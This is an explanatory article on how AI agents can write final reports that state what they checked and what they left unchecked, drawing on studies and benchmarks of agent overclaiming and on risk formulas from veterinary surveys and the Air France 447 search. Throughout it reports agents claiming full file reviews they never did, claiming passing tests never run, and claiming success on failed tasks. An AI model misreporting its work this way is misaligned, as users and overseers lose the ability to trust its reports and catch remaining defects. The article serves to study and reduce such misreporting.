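# Scope-qualified safety reports: how AI agents can state what they checked and what they did not

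## What does a scope-qualified report contain?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. When it finishes, it writes its user a final report on what it did and the results. A scope-qualified report is a final report that limits its assurance to named objects, checks and conditions, and identifies what they do not cover. A blanket assurance is a claim of safety or success with no stated limits, such as "everything works".

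A case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows why the difference matters. In a session from a public collection of developers' sessions, a coding agent rebuilt a plugin that kept hanging at startup. The plugin was for OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. The agent ran the plugin's startup routine in isolation, using a mock client that imitated the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent then told the user that the plugin "should start normally" and would not hang, but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

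The test and its result were real, but the test never touched OpenCode's actual services, and the word "should" was too weak a hedge to make that clear to the user. Yang and colleagues offer a faithful rewording. Its first sentence begins "Standalone initialization with a mock client completed in 19 ms", and its second is "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked." The user learns both what succeeded and which test to run next.

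### What the user sees of an agent's work

An agent consists of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and a harness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the software that builds the model's context, calls tools and tracks state. The model picks an action, the harness executes it and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. The recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results is the trajectory. Some actions change files on the user's machine. Others take effect in services that the agent does not control, and restoring the agent's own state does not undo them.

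Little of this reaches the final report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared reports with trajectories in 5,115 coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, the claims referred to about 9% of the actions. The method somewhat understates coverage because it matches each claim to at most one action, so four claims can cover at most four of the 59 actions. A report also doesn't need to mention every action, so the mix of claims is more informative than the coverage. About 63% of claims described an action, 32% an outcome, and only 5% something the agent had not done. Most admissions of a skipped check would fall into that 5%, along with assurances such as "I did not modify the config", so such admissions must have been rare.

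Users can read an agent's trajectory, but they seldom do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who rarely watched their agents work. Afterwards, many skimmed the outputs and change summaries, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. The sample is narrow (twelve worked for one company, and the tasks were mostly small), and one participant did read every line. Still, these programmers had a record of every change, while a user who asks an agent to tidy a customer list probably has less information to check. They all rely on the agent's report, which is often wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found that four in five reports on incomplete file reviews denied the gap or left it out.

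A blanket assurance such as "Everything still works" is a claim about every member of a set that the report never lists. Supporting it requires checking every system, because a single broken one would make it false. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, a 2026 paper on a system that checks agents' behaviour, accepts a criterion with "all", "every" or "none" as met only if the evidence covers the whole set.

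Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that no record can settle whether "our agent is safe" is true, because nobody has specified what would count for or against it. A checkable claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether the claim holds. Zhao's example is a firm that claims a person approves every external email. The rewritten claim is much narrower, but an auditor can test it. It covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent to outside addresses in March, under version 3 of one policy.

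### The parts of a full report

A full scope-qualified report has eight parts: the object and version examined, the check performed, the conditions, the result, what the agent did not check, what it could not observe, what it assumed, and who could close each gap. This list draws on several sources. Yang and colleagues want a claim of completion to name its artifact or revision, the test conditions, the supporting record and whatever remains unverified. Zhao's worksheet for claims adds next steps and what is out of reach. Other parts come from *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), which lists ten questions that the record of an institutional decision must answer. Brandes justifies each question by removing its answer and asking what a reader can no longer do, and the same test can justify each part of a scope-qualified report.

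If a report omits the version that was checked, a reader may attribute a good result to the wrong one. In another of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent pushed a fix and reported production as "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed on the older revision, and the new build had not started.

The check is the command, query or reading behind a result, and naming it lets a reader judge whether it could have produced that result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found a session that ended with "All tests pass" although the agent had only searched the text of the test files and had never started a test runner. *VeriCUA* (2026), a method for verifying the work of agents that operate computers, grades a file read or database query made after the action as attested evidence. It treats the agent's own completion message as merely asserted, which is not enough by itself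 to mark a requirement as met.

In the plugin case, the condition that mattered was the mock client, and the report did not qualify its claim accordingly. Conditions also include the data used, the machine and the time. The stated result should go no further than what the check established under those conditions. One agent filtered the output of a code-checking tool down to a line recording that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean"; a later run found a formatting error. Brandes observes that readers also overinterpret statuses, taking "accepted" to mean "true" and "released" to mean "cleared for any use", and therefore wants an explicit entry for what a status does not establish. In a synthetic record that Brandes wrote, a reviewer releases an image for a company's landing page, with a note that this does not clear the image for paid social media.

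A scope-qualified report discloses both what the agent did not check and what it could not observe, but these gaps call for different responses. The user can ask the agent to run a test it skipped, but if the agent has no access to a system, someone else must check it. Some other questions can't be settled by any available record. Zhao's worksheet has a separate row for these, with the example of what the employee who approved an email had understood. Nobody could close such a gap, and the report should say so under "who could close it."

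An assumption is a statement that the report relies on but the agent has not checked. Assumptions can expire, so Brandes asks what must stay true for a status to hold, such as a licence remaining in force. A reader can then tell when the status has lapsed, even if nobody has revoked it. The interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) shows users the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, though their accuracy hardly changed.

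The last part, who could close each gap, is easy to fill with a stock phrase. Brandes gives the example "route to the responsible reviewer", which doesn't identify the reviewer. A usable entry gives the name of the team or person and what they should try.

A report can include all eight parts and still be false, because the format doesn't prove that the agent ran the test it describes. A report can also claim too little. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported new tooltips in seven places, although one chart button had received only the supporting code. A good correction flags the button but keeps the claim for the places that did change, since withdrawing the whole claim would omit work the agent had done. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, found that all nine reports contradicted by the records had claimed completion, while none of the 21 that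 admitted partial completion or failure were contradicted. This is encouraging, but a report that claims less is also harder to contradict. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested how their proposed format changes readers' decisions.

### An invented example

In this invented example, three things read a company's customer database: an internal application for support staff, a nightly export to the finance team, and the systems of an outside delivery firm that texts customers before it arrives. The company asks an agent to convert all phone numbers to international format. The agent can access the application and the export, but not the delivery firm's systems. It knows of the firm only because the database's access list includes a login in the firm's name.

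The blanket version of its final report could read:

> The phone numbers are now in international format. I ran the tests and everything works.

The scope-qualified version:

> At 15:10 today, I applied migration 14 to the live database, converting the customer table's phone column to international format. I ran the 212 automatic tests for version 3.2 of the support application on this morning's copy of the database with the migration applied, and all passed. I also started version 1.8 of the nightly export once by hand on the same copy. It finished, and every row of the file had a number in the new format. I have not checked tonight's scheduled export from the live database or whether the finance team's spreadsheets accept the new format. The delivery firm also reads this table, and I have no access to its systems. If they reject the new format, customers may not get a text before a delivery.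 I assumed that this morning's copy has the same structure as the live database and that the access list names everyone who reads the table. I can check tonight's export file tomorrow if you ask me to. The finance team can try its spreadsheets on the sample file, and whoever manages the delivery contract can ask the firm to test one record before tomorrow's first round.

An agent could send either message after the same run, but only someone who reads the longer one would know to call the delivery firm today.

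The longer report lists who could be affected as well as which systems, because a list of systems alone would leave some people out. The customers who might miss a delivery have no login and aren't on any access list. If the agent had listed only systems, it would have written something like "partner feed: unchecked", and a busy manager could easily have missed that customers might be harmed. The finance team could be overlooked in a similar way, because it relies on an export that passed its test.

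The second assumption matters most. If somebody in marketing copies the table by hand every month under a shared login, the agent has no reason to think of it. That would be an unlisted effect, one the report omits because the agent never considered it.

### Confidence, disclaimers and permissions

A scope statement sets out what the agent checked. This information is missing from a confidence level, which expresses only how strongly the agent believes something. If the agent had written that it was 90% sure the change was safe, the user would not know whether the other 10% reflected doubt about the two systems it had tested or a guess about the delivery firm, and the sensible next step depends on which.

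*AgentEval* (2026), a method for assessing agents from retained evidence, keeps unresolved items visible by calculating a range. The lower figure is the share of all items that were confirmed, and the upper figure is the share if every unresolved item is counted as confirmed too. The true share lies between the two, provided that the settled results are sound. In the invented example, two of the three systems are confirmed and one is unresolved, so the range is 67% to 100%. This is not a confidence interval. Ten more runs of the application's tests might justify more confidence in the application, but only news from the delivery firm would narrow the range.

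Stated confidence can also mislead. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent was wrong about its own reasons about 10% of the time, and added, "It is very confident, so you don't get to know." A report can still state both scope and confidence if it ties the confidence to a named item, such as by describing the spreadsheets as untested but likely to work.

A generic disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" has no scope. Brandes graded real statements of reasons from online platforms and counted text as generic if it would be equally true of any similar decision. "AI can make mistakes" is equally true of the phone numbers, the plugin and every other task. Such a notice may make readers more cautious in general, but it gives them no reason to call the delivery firm rather than the finance team. Disclosed gaps can also become generic disclaimers if they are worded too vaguely.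 For example, "some external systems may need attention" would fit almost any database change.

People use the word "scope" for both what an agent is permitted to touch and what it examined. The authorised scope is what the agent may touch. Users set it beforehand, for example with a deny list of things the agent must never delete. The checked scope is what the agent examined. An agent may have permission to open the finance team's spreadsheets and never open them. According to Zhao, a configuration can show what an agent could do, but only a record of the run shows what it did. An agent's actions can also have effects outside both scopes. For example, the new phone format reaches a delivery firm that the agent may not touch and did not examine. The agent could truthfully report that it stayed within its permissions even though customers' texts failed to arrive.

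Wang and colleagues treat taking only authorised actions and achieving the task outcome as separate requirements, and the agent in their running example fails both. In a simulated company, it had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A list of permitted actions would have exposed the renaming but not the misdirected question, because sending messages was part of the job and the agent never checked the recipient.

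## Do agents accurately report what they checked?

Agents often misreport what they checked, usually by claiming to have done more than they did. Researchers measure this by comparing the final report with the agent's trajectory. A statement that the trajectory contradicts is an overclaim, regardless of the agent's motive or whether the task succeeded. For example, an agent that fixes a bug still overclaims if it reports running a test that it never ran.

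### Reviews of a known set of files

The most direct measurements come from OverclaimBench, a test suite by Smyth and colleagues. Each of its five scenarios gives an agent a folder of files and asks for a one-page brief. Three scenarios involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of a company's cloud infrastructure settings (100 files) and a decision on whether to release a payments service (221 files). In the other two, the agent vets 240 mathematical proofs or plans a software team's next few weeks from 519 documents. Every run's prompt also asks the agent to report how it scoped its review, which invites it to disclose any gaps.

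The study covered twelve models. Eight proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google ran in their makers' own command-line tools. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's tool, Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. Among the proprietary models, the largest scenario filled 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), so lack of room can't explain why one of these models left a file unread.

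A program measured coverage, the share of files that the agent examined. It counted a file as touched if any tool result contained at least one line that appeared only in that file, so a search for "password" that returned one such line earned credit for the whole file. Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 17.8% of the runs where agents touched every file, they read fewer than half of the lines.

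An AI judge (Claude Opus 4.8) then sorted the reports from the 774 incomplete runs. It saw each report and the list of touched and untouched files, but not the trajectory. The agent admitted that its review was incomplete in 19.6% of these runs, didn't mention it in 27.5% and falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8%. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading, which together make up 80.4% of the reports.

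| Model | Incomplete runs | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a full review | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
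| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

Every model misled in more than half of its incomplete reviews, though in different ways. Opus 5 never silently omitted a gap; it either admitted it or denied it. Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim and would rank first on that measure alone, but about three-quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading. Within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than weaker ones.

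In one run, Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported reading all of them in full. Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the payments service and told the user it had read them all, "not a sample". False claims of completeness were about as common among agents that had seen less than a tenth of the material as among those that had seen almost all of it.

The silent omissions are harder to spot because every statement in a report can be true even when the report leaves out what the agent didn't check. GPT-5.6-terra accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show the model its text, and the agent had never opened 85 of them. Most readers would probably take that sentence as evidence of a thorough review.

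Agents falsely claimed a full review 409 times, and only 366 runs touched every file. Even if the reports from all 366 runs claimed a full review, more than half of all such claims on this benchmark were false.

That figure would not carry over to everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly by running Claude Opus on them, which may have made the test harder for Anthropic's models than for the others. The benchmark shows that current agents will misreport a long, tedious but feasible review even without pressure or instructions to lie, but it can't show how often users encounter such reports.

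The AI judge is another weak point. Smyth and colleagues had it repeat each verdict eight times, and it was unanimous on 91.1% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report denied the gap or merely omitted it, which doesn't affect the total number of misleading reports. But repetition tests consistency, so it wouldn't reveal a bias that affects every verdict. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared their own AI judge with a person on 99 claims from real sessions. The judge rated 67% of the claims as supported, and the person only 36%. Their judge had to search a log for supporting actions, while the OverclaimBench judge had an easier task because it received the list of untouched files and only had to interpret the report.

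### Dividing the work among subagents

If agents overclaim because they cut long reviews short, dividing the work might help. Many agents can start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of the task and report back. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents in half the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

Agents that had to use subagents did better reviews than agents that worked alone. On average, they touched 97.3% of the files, up from 86.9%, and reported 69.6% of the defects that the researchers had planted, up from 49.9%. The number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

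Misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 of 600 runs because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review was still incomplete, the agent almost never disclosed the gap. Some of the percentages for single models are based on very few cases (Opus 5 had only six incomplete reviews with subagents), and the reviews that stayed incomplete despite the extra help may be unusual.

An agent that delegates also has to describe work it did not do. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". (A system card describes how a developer tested a model.) The main agent may then not know which files went unread, and to report truthfully it would have to attribute the reading to the subagents and say whether anyone had confirmed it. Fable 5 did this in one infrastructure review. It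 named the parts it had read itself and the parts it had delegated, and said it had verified the main delegated findings.

### What an admission tells the reader

The planted defects show the harm a false claim can do. They included full payment-card numbers that a billing service stored and returned, a backup job that reported success while failing, and incorrect steps in three proofs. Before the runs, Smyth and colleagues recorded every line an agent would need in order to find each defect. Agents reported the defect 83.2% of the time when all of those lines reached them, and 1.8% of the time when any were missing.

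Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Those that did not mention a gap in their coverage missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times the rate for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted their coverage was partial missed the most, at 76.8%.

The comparison partly reflects the difficulty of the task, because many of the admissions came from the proof scenario, where defects were especially hard to find. It therefore doesn't show that admitting a gap makes a review worse. The figure does show that the admissions were informative, since they gave users good reason to think that problems remained, and problems did remain. Users who received a false claim of completeness also had many undiscovered defects, but the report gave them a reason to stop looking.

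Fable 5 missed the only planted defect in two of its infrastructure reviews, but only one of its reports accurately described what it had checked. The defect was a fraud alarm whose automatic response had been switched off. In one run, the agent reported reading "all ~100 files across every stack", although it had never opened 22 of them, including the file with the alarm. In the other, it separated the parts it had read in full from those it had only searched for specific problems, and it listed those problems: open network access, certain account permissions and access granted to other accounts. The monitoring files were among those it had only searched. A reader who knows the system could see that this search would not reveal a switched-off alarm response, and could then check the alarms.

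The best admissions were as specific as the scope-qualified reports described earlier. In one proof review, Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, broke that number down by folder, and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

*AgentSWE* supports the same conclusion for a different task, building agents. The builders wrote 61 final reports, of which 40 claimed completion, and the builders' own records contradicted nine of those 40. A report counted as an overclaim only if the builder's actions, files or feedback already contradicted it. If the product later failed a hidden test, that alone was not enough.

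In four of the nine cases, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both trial cases, but the finished file differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 called a web-research agent complete and validated, and said that every citation resolved. One round earlier, the grader had given the agent 5 points out of 100 on both trial cases and found no matching citations.

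Nothing contradicted the other 21 reports, which admitted partial completion or failure, but the sample is small. Even if one in eight such reports were false, a sample of 21 would contain no false ones about 6% of the time. Another limitation is that an AI system proposed the labels, although the researchers reviewed them. Still, as in OverclaimBench, admissions of incomplete work were much more reliable than claims of completion.

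### Reports from real coding sessions

Benchmarks can't measure how common the problem is in ordinary work, so Yang and colleagues sampled real sessions from the public collection SWE-chat. They compared the claims in one report per session with the record of the work before it. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

"Unfaithful" is broader than "overclaim" here because it covers claims that the record contradicts as well as claims that go beyond what the record establishes. Yang and colleagues did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test for it. They included every report in the total even when some of its claims could not be settled, so the true share could be higher. The developers had all chosen to log their sessions in public repositories, so they may not resemble programmers inside companies.

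To find out what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues turned to a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. They sorted these into four categories, and some claims belonged to more than one:

- Overstated success made up 69.3%. The agent claimed that the work was complete, that it handled some condition or that it produced some effect, and the record did not bear this out.
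- Misreported observations made up 13.3%. One agent reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14 after it created four new ones.
- Faulty technical explanations made up 12.4%. One agent blamed silent audio on a particular browser function, although none of its tests had isolated that function.
- Misattributed evidence made up 8.3%. One agent told a user that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request (a proposal to merge code into a project) had closed more than an hour before the fix existed.

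Many agents in the largest category had done real work and run real checks, as with the plugin test described earlier, but then made broader claims than those checks could support.

In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update an existing pull request. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". The tests did pass, but they didn't check where the code was pushed. The agent had pushed it to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

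In another case, a database had to have the same indexes (structures that speed up searches) whether its tables were newly created, rebuilt or recovered. The agent announced "All tasks complete" after two tests of the indexes passed. But if a table already had a key made up of several columns, the code stopped before the step that ensured the indexes were there. The tests had not established what would happen if such a table was missing its indexes.

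A narrower report would have helped in both cases, but it would have been easier to write in the first case. The agent knew where it had pushed the code and could have named the destination, which would have exposed the mistake. To qualify the database claim, the agent would have had to notice a condition that it had not considered and its tests had not covered.

In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, users needed an average of 4.3 further turns (median 3) to sort out a false claim. The agent's recorded working time averaged 12.7 minutes (median 5.6), excluding the time users spent reading, testing and thinking. Users expressed dissatisfaction in about 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions, although some of that frustration was probably about software that still didn't work. A false claim can also spread beyond the conversation. The wrong count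 of pending tasks had gone into a project file, so the agent had to correct the file too.

These costs cover only the errors that somebody caught. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real sessions, has the same limit. It covers 20,574 sessions in 1,639 repositories, and it identified problems by looking for developers' objections to something the agent had done. It found seven recurring forms of problem. Inaccurate self-reporting accounts for 22.58% of these episodes, according to Smyth and colleagues. A developer who believes a false report has no reason to object to it, so false reports that nobody discovered would be missing from the data.

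Tang and colleagues also found that problems became less frequent overall, while inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of them. That share would have grown even if the rate of misreporting had stayed the same, so agents don't necessarily misreport more often than they used to. The two studies are not fully independent, because Yang and colleagues drew their 339 claims from the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled. They collected the 435 reports separately.

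### Reports on tasks that failed

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim success on tasks they have failed by comparing their claims with the actual end state in two existing benchmarks. In tau2-bench, where agents handle simulated customer-service requests, they claimed success in 45–48% of failed runs when only the agent could act on the system, and in 3% of failed runs in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also act. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps, a coding agent claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which it explicitly stated whether it had succeeded.

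Agents misreport failure at rates ranging from 3% to 76%, so no single number describes how often it happens. This is only a guess, but the telecom rate may be low because the customer has to try the repair and can tell the agent that the phone still doesn't work, which would make a false claim harder to sustain.

Advani also tested whether AI judges could spot the false claims, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65 on tau2-bench, and the judges scored only 0.54 on AppWorld. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies scored 0.83 and 0.95, respectively. On tau2-bench, the judges relied on confident closing language instead of checking what had changed. A judge that receives independent measurements, like the file lists in OverclaimBench, is much better placed to tell whether the job was done than one that has only a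 confident message and a long log.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave agents tasks they could not complete because of broken tools, missing files or decoy sources. Smyth and colleagues report that the agents concealed the obstacle and claimed success. Agents also misreport when nothing blocks them, as in OverclaimBench, whose tasks are all feasible.

Developers now look for this behaviour themselves. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's system cards for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 include a score for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. The three GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. A developer's figure for ordinary coding traffic could be far lower without contradicting that result, because most coding tasks don't require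 an agent to read hundreds of files.

### Why agents overclaim

Researchers' most common explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by scoring its attempts at tasks. If the grader can't verify everything the agent did, an agent that discloses a gap in its checks may score lower than one that falsely claims to have checked everything. Training then reinforces the false claim.

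There is some evidence that training can reward models for overclaiming success. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that only looked successful. OpenAI could inspect its own training, so its account deserves weight, though it concerns one model. Yang and colleagues point to Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. This suggests that training against a flawed judge can lead a model to write reassuring text, but Qwen-AgentWorld was not describing its own work. Smyth and colleagues did not test whether such rewards caused the overclaims in their benchmark.

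Misgeneralised goals could also lead to false reports, even if no grader was ever fooled. Suppose the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Finishing the task and saying it was finished would then always have earned the same reward, so training would not have favoured either goal. A model that had learned to aim for the statement would behave perfectly until it met a task where the work was tedious but the statement was still easy to make, such as reading 240 proofs.

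OverclaimBench can't distinguish these two explanations, because both predict false claims on long reviews. Researchers could test them by training some models on tasks where a false report earns a reward and others on tasks where the question never comes up, then comparing how the two groups report on long reviews. Neither Smyth and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran such an experiment.

Smyth and colleagues did run a small probe of a different idea, that a model may recognise a familiar argument instead of checking the one in front of it. They gave a model a single file with a defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without mentioning the change. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. This fits the idea, but Smyth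 and colleagues present the idea as an interpretation, not an established mechanism. It could explain why an agent misses an error in a file it has read and then claims to have checked the file line by line, but not why an agent claims to have read 239 files it never opened.

Poor signalling of failures is the cause with the best experimental support. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* suggests that agents may not take a tool error seriously when it appears only as a line of text in one step. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents made up either a value or an excuse for not giving one, depending on the prompt, in 10–25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the failure as a failure. When it did, agents reported the problem honestly. None of the nine production prompts that the study audited specified what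 to do when a tool fails.

This result does not easily extend to the file reviews. When an agent stops after 41 of 100 files, no tool has failed, so there is no error to report more clearly. The best-tested explanation for overclaiming therefore does not account for the form that has been measured most thoroughly.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the order of actions in 2,327 final reports with both the plan the agent wrote before starting and its recorded actions. When agents kept to their plans, their reports tended to match what they did. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. An agent that writes up what it intended to do would produce this pattern, and would also claim to have read every file if that was the plan. But the evidence is a correlation in the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't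 establish how the false statements arise.

Agents often fail to act on evidence of an error that is already in their trajectory. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs, and in 72% of them the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. They also found that false reports can come from the harness rather than the model. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Training a model to report more carefully would not have changed those answers.

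## How much should a clean check reassure the reader?

A sizeable risk can remain even when a report describes a clean check accurately. How much remains depends on how likely harm was before the check and how reliably the check would have found it. Vets have formulas for estimating this when they want to declare a country free of a parasite, and so do search teams that sweep a stretch of seabed and find no wreck. These formulas also work for an agent's final report.

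### One clean result

Let p be the probability, before any check, that the agent's change has harmed a particular area, such as one of the systems that read a database. Let s be the probability that the check detects the harm if it exists. Assume for now that the check never raises a false alarm.

Imagine 1,000 changes to a customer database, each with a 10% chance of breaking the support application (p = 0.10), and tests that catch 90% of such breakages (s = 0.9). The application breaks in 100 cases, of which the tests catch 90 and miss 10. The tests also pass in the 900 cases where nothing broke. That makes 910 clean results, and 10 of them, or 1.1%, hide a broken application. In general:

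probability of harm after a clean result = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

The top of the fraction is the harm the check misses, and the bottom is the share of all checks that come back clean. *Combining information from surveys of several species* (Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues, 2011) used the equivalent formula for the absence of harm, (1 − p) / (1 − ps), to assess whether Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway were free of a fox tapeworm that causes a serious disease in people.

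If s = 0, the probability stays at p. An agent that can't see the delivery firm's systems could truthfully write "I found no problems at the delivery firm", but that should not reassure the reader at all.

Wahlström and colleagues could assume no false alarms because they counted follow-up tests of suspicious samples as part of the check. An agent comes close to this if it investigates every failed test, but not if it reruns a failing test until it passes. If each run has an independent 90% chance of catching the fault, and the agent reports success if any of three attempts passes, s drops to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

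### Three systems, one out of reach

In the customer-database example, the agent ran 212 tests on the support application, ran the nightly export once by hand, and had no access to the delivery firm. The values of p and s below are invented.

| System | Harm before the check (p) | Strength of the check (s) | Harm after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support application | 10% | 0.9 | 1.1% |
| Nightly export | 5% | 0.5 | 2.6% |
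| Delivery firm | 8% | 0 | 8% |

If the three risks are independent, the chance of no harm at all is the product of the three separate chances of no harm. Before the checks, that is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.92, which leaves a 21% chance of some harm. The work on the first two systems has roughly halved this to 11%, but the delivery firm now suffers harm in about 70% of the harmful cases, up from 37%.

The user can decide from this what to do next. Even a perfect test of the application would only cut the total from 11% to 10%. Asking the delivery firm to try one record would cut it to below 8%, even if that test catches only half of all problems. The 11% covers only the three systems on the list, so the true figure would be higher if the database is also read by a system the agent didn't think of.

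### The strength of the check

If a report says what the agent examined but not how, the reader has to guess s, and the guess can be far off. Sweden and Finland both had people dissect rodents and check the livers for the tapeworm. Wahlström and colleagues assumed that Finland's experienced biologists would spot about 90% of infections and that Sweden's lay dissectors would spot about 9%. In the years when Sweden examined 1,000 rodents, its survey had about a 20% chance of detecting the parasite if it was present. With Finnish-level skill, the chance would have been 88%.

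Planted defects in the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues give a rough s of 0.83 for agents when they had read all the evidence and 0.02 when they had not. At those rates, a clean check would lower a 10% risk to about 2% after a full reading but would hardly change it otherwise, and "checked the file" could describe either case.

A check can also fail for a reason nobody has noticed. After Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009, search crews listened for the two acoustic beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, put the chance of detecting at least one beacon within range at 77%. Searchers eventually found the wreck in an area those crews had thoroughly covered. The one beacon that investigators recovered made no sound even on a fully charged battery, which suggests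 that both had failed in the crash and that the true chance of detection was close to zero.

Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map assuming they had failed, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) notes that a team that assumed the area was empty because it had been searched would not have found the wreck.

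Stone and colleagues also allowed for such doubts in a simple way. Aircraft had searched the ocean for almost six days before anyone saw debris, so they assumed a 70% chance that this search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. A user can do the same with an agent's tests. If there is a 20% chance that the test copy of the database never received the change, s for the application falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the remaining risk rises from 1.1% to 3%.

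### Coverage by count and coverage by risk

Stone and colleagues calculate the chance that a search succeeds by multiplying the probability that the object is in each area by the chance of detecting it there, then adding the results. A similar sum gives coverage by risk, the share of the expected harm that the checks would have caught. For the customer database, it is (0.10 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 0) divided by 0.23, or 50%. Coverage by count is two systems out of three, or 67%.

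A large number of checks can provide little evidence. Between 2000 and 2009, Swedish meat inspectors examined about 295,000 pigs and wild boars, while laboratories tested fewer than 3,000 foxes, yet the foxes provided most of the evidence about whether a tapeworm was present. According to Wahlström and colleagues, inspecting the pigs gave less than a 1% chance per year of detecting the tapeworm, and inspecting the wild boars never gave more than about 3%, because few of these animals would carry it and inspectors would miss most cases.

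File reviews have the same weakness. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use subagents, the agents touched 97% of the files but reported only 70% of the planted defects. In the infrastructure review, an agent could read 99 of the 100 files and cover none of the planted risk.

Counts are still worth reporting, because anyone with the trajectory can verify them, whereas coverage by risk depends on somebody's judgement of what matters. But the report should also name the omitted items, because a user can't judge "97 of 100 files" without knowing whether the other three were icons or the payment code.

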